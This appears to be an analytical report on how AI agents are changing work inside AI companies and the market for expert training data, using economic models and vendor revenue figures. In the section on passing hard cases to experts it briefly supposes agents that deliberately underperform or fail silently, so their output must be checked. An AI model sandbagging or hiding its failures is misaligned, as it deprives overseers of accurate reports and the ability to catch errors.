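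Mowshowitz reports that after METR's assessment appeared in November, Greenblatt said he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast fits his earlier guess, since labour that is 1.55 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's central estimate is well above his forecast, although some of its alternative analyses are not. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modelling that led to the much higher estimate of 10.

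The November result suggests that Greenblatt's forecast for the year was too low. It doesn't prove that the staff were right in March, because Anthropic had much stronger models by October. Greenblatt's objection to the poll is still sound, because the poll's figure could describe three different quantities and so doesn't show how close a company is to doubling its pace.

### Two camps, and what could separate them

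At the CSET workshop in July 2025, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people at everything. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that members of the two groups often talked past each other, because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The report describes four such pictures:

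| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Nearly everything | It keeps accelerating | Less and less |
| Fizzle | More and more | It levels off, because research yields too little to keep the gains compounding | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Only some tasks | The remaining tasks limit it | The tasks AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | The old tasks | It may be very fast | New kinds of task that progress turns out to need |

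New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can interpret it to fit their view. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general ability, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software and predict a sudden improvement once it was fixed. Similarly, those who expect fast progress see agents' success at coding as the start of an explosion in AI progress. Those who expect slow progress think coding is unusually easy to specify and check, so succeeding at it quickly only means AI will reach the hard part sooner.

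Of METR's two November publications, the assessment of Anthropic supports those who expect acceleration, while the one on failed test designs supports those who expect judgement to become the bottleneck. Both views can be true if agents have sped up most of the work and the remaining human work does not yet limit the overall pace.

Toner and colleagues list indicators that would help and mark six as especially valuable. Three are models' abilities to complete long tasks, to complete "messy" tasks whose goals are vague or whose results are hard to measure, and to learn new facts and skills while working. The other three come from inside AI companies: the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff delegate, measurements of the pace of research, and researchers' own impressions.

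The length of tasks that models can complete is the easiest of these to follow, but both camps can accept that it will keep rising, so it won't show which is right. Performance on messy tasks is more informative, especially when compared with the pace of research. If agents remained poor at designing tests and choosing goals for another two years but progress kept accelerating, those skills would not be the bottleneck that the second camp expects. If progress instead levelled off while staff spent nearly all their time on that work, Amdahl's law would describe the situation better.

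Two indicators that the workshop did not mark as especially valuable deserve more weight. One is the list of tasks that people at AI companies do, because only a record of how they spend their time can distinguish old tasks that AI never learned from new tasks that progress created. The other is spending, especially how much of the computing for experiments goes to experiments that agents designed. A company that gave agents a large share of this scarce resource would show that it trusts their judgement, and total spending would help to answer Tadepalli's question about whether labour or computing caused the acceleration.

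The camps would also have to commit to predictions in advance. Each could forecast the pace of progress, the computing power used for experiments and the hours of human work at Anthropic or OpenAI by the end of 2027, and state which results would change its mind. An outside evaluator with access like METR's could then check the forecasts, even if the company published only the evaluator's verdict.

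## How the work is divided within and between AI companies

When agents do most of the tasks, a company still has to decide who handles their failures and which kinds of expertise to buy from outside. Economists studied both decisions long before AI, and their models help show what would change if agents acquired an expert's judgement.

### Passing hard cases to experts

Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model of companies that work this way. Less knowledgeable workers try every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to experts, who spend their time only on those. This arrangement suits work that depends on tacit knowledge, because experts can't write out a plan in advance and nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has tried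 it.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI agents to Garicano's model. In the 2025 version of their paper, every person or agent has a level of knowledge *z*, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of an expert's day, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer. An expert with a full day can support *n* workers, each attempting one task, where

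*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1

Suppose an engineer spends a tenth of a day on every task that an agent fails. Claude succeeds at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks. At that rate, the number of tasks one engineer can cover in a day is

*n* = 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.24) ≈ 42

At a success rate of 95%, the engineer could cover 200. This increase of only a quarter in the success rate cuts the share of tasks that need the engineer by almost four-fifths.

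The calculation assumes that agents detect their own failures and ask for help. An agent that deletes the wrong column of data or deliberately underperforms does not ask, so someone also has to check the tasks that appear to have succeeded. The last column of the table adds about five minutes of checking per task.

| Agents' success rate | Tasks per engineer if agents report every failure | Tasks per engineer if someone checks every result |
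|---|---|---|
| 76% | 42 | 29 |
| 95% | 200 | 67 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 91 |
| 100% | No limit | 100 |

When the agents' work has to be checked, improving the agents soon stops helping much, and the company gains more by making each check faster. Something close to this happened at Anthropic when human code review became a bottleneck.

### A hundred people and their agents

Anthropic expects AI to let companies with 100 employees get as much done as companies with 1,000, since each person will direct "a pyramid of agents". If agents take over most of AI development while people still set its direction, Anthropic thinks 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

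The formula roughly estimates how reliable the agents would have to be. Suppose an engineer without agents finishes four tasks a day and can fix anything an agent gets wrong. Raising output tenfold, to 40 tasks a day, would require a success rate of 75%, while a hundredfold increase would require 97.5% and a thousandfold increase 99.75%. The tenfold claim is therefore plausible for coding tasks like the ones Claude already does. But if the engineer spent five minutes checking each result, even perfect agents would raise output only 25-fold, so the larger claims depend on people checking very little.

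Anthropic names no company that has achieved the tenfold gain, and employee counts can be misleading evidence of one. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, reports that the data company Surge AI had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024 and 250 employees and consultants, or $4.8 million per person. But Surge also relies on more than a million contractors. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), the chief executive of Surge's rival Mercor, says his company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. That salary figure excludes pay for the outside experts whose knowledge Mercor sells.

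A small company can thus depend on a lot of human labour that isn't on its payroll. Testing Anthropic's claim would require counting contractors' and suppliers' hours too.

### Where the next experts come from

Ide and Talamàs find that the effect on people depends on how much the agents know. "Basic" agents, which know about as much as today's workers, move people from routine work to solving hard problems. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct many cheap agents. The least knowledgeable lose because they compete with agents and get help from less capable experts. With "advanced" agents, which know as much as today's experts, the least knowledgeable people also gain because they can ask an agent for help, while some of the weaker experts return to routine work.

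If agents can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most but the economy produces less. These theoretical results rest on strong assumptions, including plentiful computing power and more work than people and agents together can do. Anthropic seems to have both kinds of agent, since Claude does routine engineering and also finds bugs that very good engineers missed.

Ide and Talamàs treat each person's knowledge as fixed, so their model can't show how a beginner becomes an expert. Medical coders learn partly by coding hundreds of ordinary records and seeing what their seniors change. If agents code those records, trainees may never learn what a normal record looks like, which would make abnormal ones harder to recognise.

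Evidence from other professions is mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Beane and Anthony, who found that junior analysts at investment banks became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors had once worked on. They also cite a 2022 survey of lawyers who work on mergers that found automated document review let junior lawyers spend more time with clients and on legal analysis. That survey predates the agents that can now do some of the legal analysis.

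Anthropic doesn't say whether it hires fewer junior staff, but its employees describe changes that could affect how juniors learn. One recalls that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Asking Claude is faster, but the employee calls each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration". Colleagues pass on much of their relational knowledge during these favours, often without noticing. Another employee said they would have been mildly impressed if a junior colleague had produced what Claude did in one or two days.

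However, a company could go a long time without running short of experts. Suppose 5% of them leave each year and nobody replaces them. After ten years, 60% remain. If agents' success rate has risen from 76% to 95%, each expert can cover almost five times as many tasks, and the smaller group can handle nearly three times as much work as before. If the success rate hasn't changed, the group can handle 40% less. Companies that stop training juniors are therefore counting on agents to keep improving and on the remaining experts to keep up with changes in their field.

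Each company also has a reason to let others train juniors, because a junior who becomes an expert can take a job elsewhere. AI developers already benefit from training by other employers. The doctors and lawyers who write their rubrics learned their professions at hospitals and law firms, which paid them through years of slow and imperfect work.

A hospital could test how much routine work trainees need by randomly assigning them to three groups for six months. One group would code ordinary records by hand, another would check agents' work, and the third would handle only the records that agents failed on. All the trainees would then code the same difficult records without AI. If those who had handled only failures did best, losing routine work would matter less than it seems.

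### Making expertise or buying it

A company can buy experts' work from another company instead of training its own experts. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist at all, when people could buy everything they need from one another. He answered that using a market has costs, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, and write and enforce a contract. A company does a task itself when that costs less than buying it, and it stops growing when doing another task itself would no longer cost less.

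The economist Robin Hanson applied this question to AI in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Drexler had pictured AI as many narrow services, often from separate suppliers. Hanson read Drexler's critics, including Ngo and Shah, as predicting a few large "lumps", services that cover so many tasks that dividing them would be very inefficient. He compared this prediction to that of Marx and Engels, who expected a single monopolist to come to dominate each industry.

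Hanson argues that most scholars no longer expect unregulated companies to grow very large. Companies tend to make something themselves when they must coordinate it closely with their main decisions or when a contract can't describe it well. Without such a reason, smaller companies are usually more efficient. He thinks people who fear very large AI providers should worry more about other factors that favour large companies, such as the fixed cost of complying with regulation and the incentive to pool patents.

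The critics thought AI would be different. Ngo argued that services that need the same faculties work better as one system. Another reviewer, Peter McCluskey, suspected that dividing software into modules matters less in machine learning than in ordinary programming. He also thought that having people approve every subtask could delay a cure for cancer by hours to months. Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones would need more.

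The critics have been more accurate about the technology, but even with a large general model, one company need not sell every product. The model's developer can rent it to thousands of specialist firms, each of which adds its own records, tests and customers. How large the developer grows depends on whether it can also do the specialists' work, which depends more on domain judgement than on the model's design.

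### The market for expert data

AI developers buy much of that judgement from outside. Coase's reasoning might suggest that they should keep this work in-house, because good data is hard to describe in a contract. According to Contrary Research, in 2022 Surge relabelled a collection of Reddit posts that Google had sent to workers in India to be sorted by emotion. Surge's staff, who knew American internet culture, judged 30% of the labels to be badly wrong. One sarcastic post about cold McDonald's was labelled "love". Surge sells labelling, so it had an interest in finding errors, but the example shows how a buyer can pay for thousands of labels without seeing what is wrong with them.

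Buying data from a vendor still has a large advantage for a developer that needs cardiologists one month and tax lawyers the next. Mercor says its network includes more than five million experts. In August 2026, Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $75 to $150 an hour for specialists in medicine, law, finance and engineering, and $25 to $50 for general work.

Most of the recent revenues in the table come from Contrary Research. Surge's figure is from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, and Mercor's is from the financial documents on which The Information based *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

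| Company | Revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Handshake | $1 billion | Annual rate in 2026, gross |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026, gross |
| micro1 | $500 million | Annual rate in August 2026, gross |
| Turing | About $300 million | Annual rate, date not given |
| Prime Intellect | More than $100 million | Annual rate in July 2026 |

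An annual rate projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the revenue earned over the past year. Gross revenue also includes the money paid to expert contractors. Mercor pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of the same documents. It therefore kept about $200 million of the $614 million, before its other costs.

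About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that develop general AI models. It has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments alone. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

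These customers can leave quickly. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale, presumably because a rival could learn what a developer is working on from its orders for training data. Mercor gained from this, but then lost Meta's business after a security breach, as Dina (2026) describes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* argues that such companies seem to have no lasting protection against competitors.

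### What developers do for themselves

There is much less evidence about what AI developers have brought in-house. Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations* argues that developers now do the easiest data work themselves and use suppliers for scarce expertise and independent checks. It cites a job at Anthropic that covers everything from deciding what data to get to using it in production, and Anthropic's statement that some of Claude's training data comes from inside the company. But the job also includes managing suppliers, so Anthropic may be controlling its purchases more closely without buying less. At OpenAI, a central data team manages suppliers, while individual teams and researchers at some other developers sign their own contracts.

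The frontier-company employee who used AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments shows how a developer might buy less from outside suppliers. If agents could write useful environments without an expert, a developer would have little reason to pay Mercor for them. Mercor seems to be preparing for such a change. In July it bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

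Agents could also make it easier to buy data. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes developers who have begun training models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps. Some have stopped using suppliers whose data was messy. A buyer who can measure what a dataset is worth doesn't need a contract that describes good data perfectly. Agents that run such comparisons cheaply, as they did on Curation-Bench, weaken one of the main reasons Coase gave for doing work in-house.

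Buying data according to its effect on a test works only if the test is sound. 硅星人Pro also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A developer that bought data according to its effect on those problems could have paid for the wrong examples.

### Know-how that a company can copy

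The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underestimate AI companies because they think about how clever each AI worker will be, and not about what digital workers can do together. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he writes that these workers "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved". Distilling a model means training another one on its answers. A company could run a thousand copies of its best AI engineer, each with the same tacit knowledge, which it can't do with a human engineer.

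Ide and Talamàs argue that when a model learns from examples, it stores what it has learned as numbers that a machine can use but a person can't read. The knowledge is still tacit for people, but a company can copy it as easily as any other file. The main cost of each extra copy is the computing power to run it.

However, a copy contains only what the original learned. Kramper's agent matched a construction expert on 81% of decisions, so a thousand copies would all differ from the expert on the other 19%, and they would share every mistake. Some know-how is also less useful at another company. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A perfect copy of one hospital's medical coding agent might be wrong about what another hospital's insurers accept.

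Know-how stored in a file is also easier to steal. A rival that steals a model gets everything the model has learned, rather than the one person's knowledge it would get by hiring an engineer. The breach that lost Mercor its work for Meta exposed about four terabytes of data, according to 硅星人Pro. As know-how becomes easier to copy, companies have to guard it more carefully, and sharing it with suppliers becomes riskier.

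Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that some of the most valuable know-how isn't tacit. The company said the evidence it withheld could speed up other developers. If they could benefit from reading it, someone has already put that knowledge into words. Collins would call it relational knowledge. Anthropic may have been overcautious, and outsiders can't check. But if it was right, secrecy protects at least part of a leading developer's advantage, and an agent with access to the company's files could learn that part without years of experience.

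### Three ways to divide the industry

The companies that train general models could also sell the specialist products. Specialist firms could instead keep their data and judgement and rent the models. Or agents could make training so easy that any firm can have its own model. Each outcome depends on different abilities.

| Outcome | What has to be true | Evidence it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| General developers absorb specialist products | Agents can judge specialist work, and developers can get the data | Model-written rubrics that matched physicians' rubrics in training |
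| Specialist firms rent general models | Private records and current domain judgement stay valuable | Constantin's account of guarded company data; Kramper's construction agent |
| Any firm trains its own model | Agents can prepare data and train models with little expert help | PostTrainBench and Curation-Bench |

General models have a good record against specialised ones. Ide and Talamàs cite 2023 studies in which GPT-4 outperformed models built for medicine and a version of GPT-4 outperformed a model trained on financial data. They also cite a survey of about 100 large companies, in which 94% used existing general models and 6% were building their own. This evidence is old, though, and a bank that uses GPT-4 hasn't necessarily bought a finished banking product from OpenAI.

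Developers can also get round a company's refusal to share its data by hiring its former employees, a practice described in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (TechCrunch, October 2025). A former banker can explain how a bank values a company, which may be enough to write a good training environment. But they can't supply the bank's client files or knowledge that has changed since they left. General developers are therefore most likely to absorb products in fields with public rules, stable standards and plenty of former employees. In medicine, they can't do without specialists until they fix the weakness of model-written rubrics on rare, dangerous errors.

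Renting suits a specialist firm whose knowledge differs from the model's. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), a later version of the hierarchy model, people and AI have different knowledge, so neither ranks above the other. By combining their knowledge, they can solve problems neither could solve alone. In medical coding, an agent can search the whole code set in seconds, while an experienced coder may know which claims an insurer has begun to reject. A firm with both can offer a service that the model's developer can't easily match.

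Specialist firms may lose this advantage, though, if they sell their data. 硅星人Pro describes the founder of a profitable app who asked a friend at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, where the technology was going. The friend advised him to stop making products and sell his data. People in the industry say that a record of how one user carried out a task can fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a piece of work about 10,000. At those prices, 10,000 user records are worth at least 10 million yuan. But the buyer can use the records to build a competing product, so a firm that sells them gives up its head start.

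Foody expects more companies to train their own models, starting from an open model and spending a fraction of what leading developers spend. He calls it "essential" for companies to own their intelligence. His company, Mercor, sells the data and tests they would need, so he has an interest in this outcome. PostTrainBench partly supports his prediction, because agents improved small models considerably at little cost. But the benchmark supplied the tests, while a hospital, for example, would first have to build its own and correct its old records.

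Even cheap training may not pay for a single hospital. Suppose it costs $200,000 to prepare the data and train a coding model, mostly for specialists' time. The hospital's own model then processes each record for 2 cents, while a rented one charges 10. The hospital has to process

$200,000 ÷ $0.08 = 2.5 million

records to recover the cost. With 40,000 stays a year, that would take more than 60 years. A specialist firm serving 100 such hospitals would need less than eight months. If agents cut the initial cost to $20,000, the single hospital would still need more than six years, and the codes change every year. Some hospitals might train a model anyway to keep patients' records in the building. On cost alone, though, better agents would help specialist firms to train models well before they helped most of those firms' customers.

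Specialist firms therefore look safest where records are private, rules change often and many customers need the same product. At present they can rent a general model for the hardest work and train a small one for the rest. Their position would be much weaker if agents learned to prepare messy records and recognise dangerous errors without specialists, because a developer of general models could then enter each field at little cost.

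Mercor expects to earn more revenue from AI start-ups and large companies than from general AI developers by 2028, and expects the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. These forecasts are a rough guide to what happens, since they come from material meant to attract investors, and a fall in the developers' share could also mean that they had learned to make the data themselves. Knowing what the new customers were buying would be more informative. If they mostly paid for tests, they would probably be choosing between rented models, while large orders for training data would mean that they had begun to build their own.
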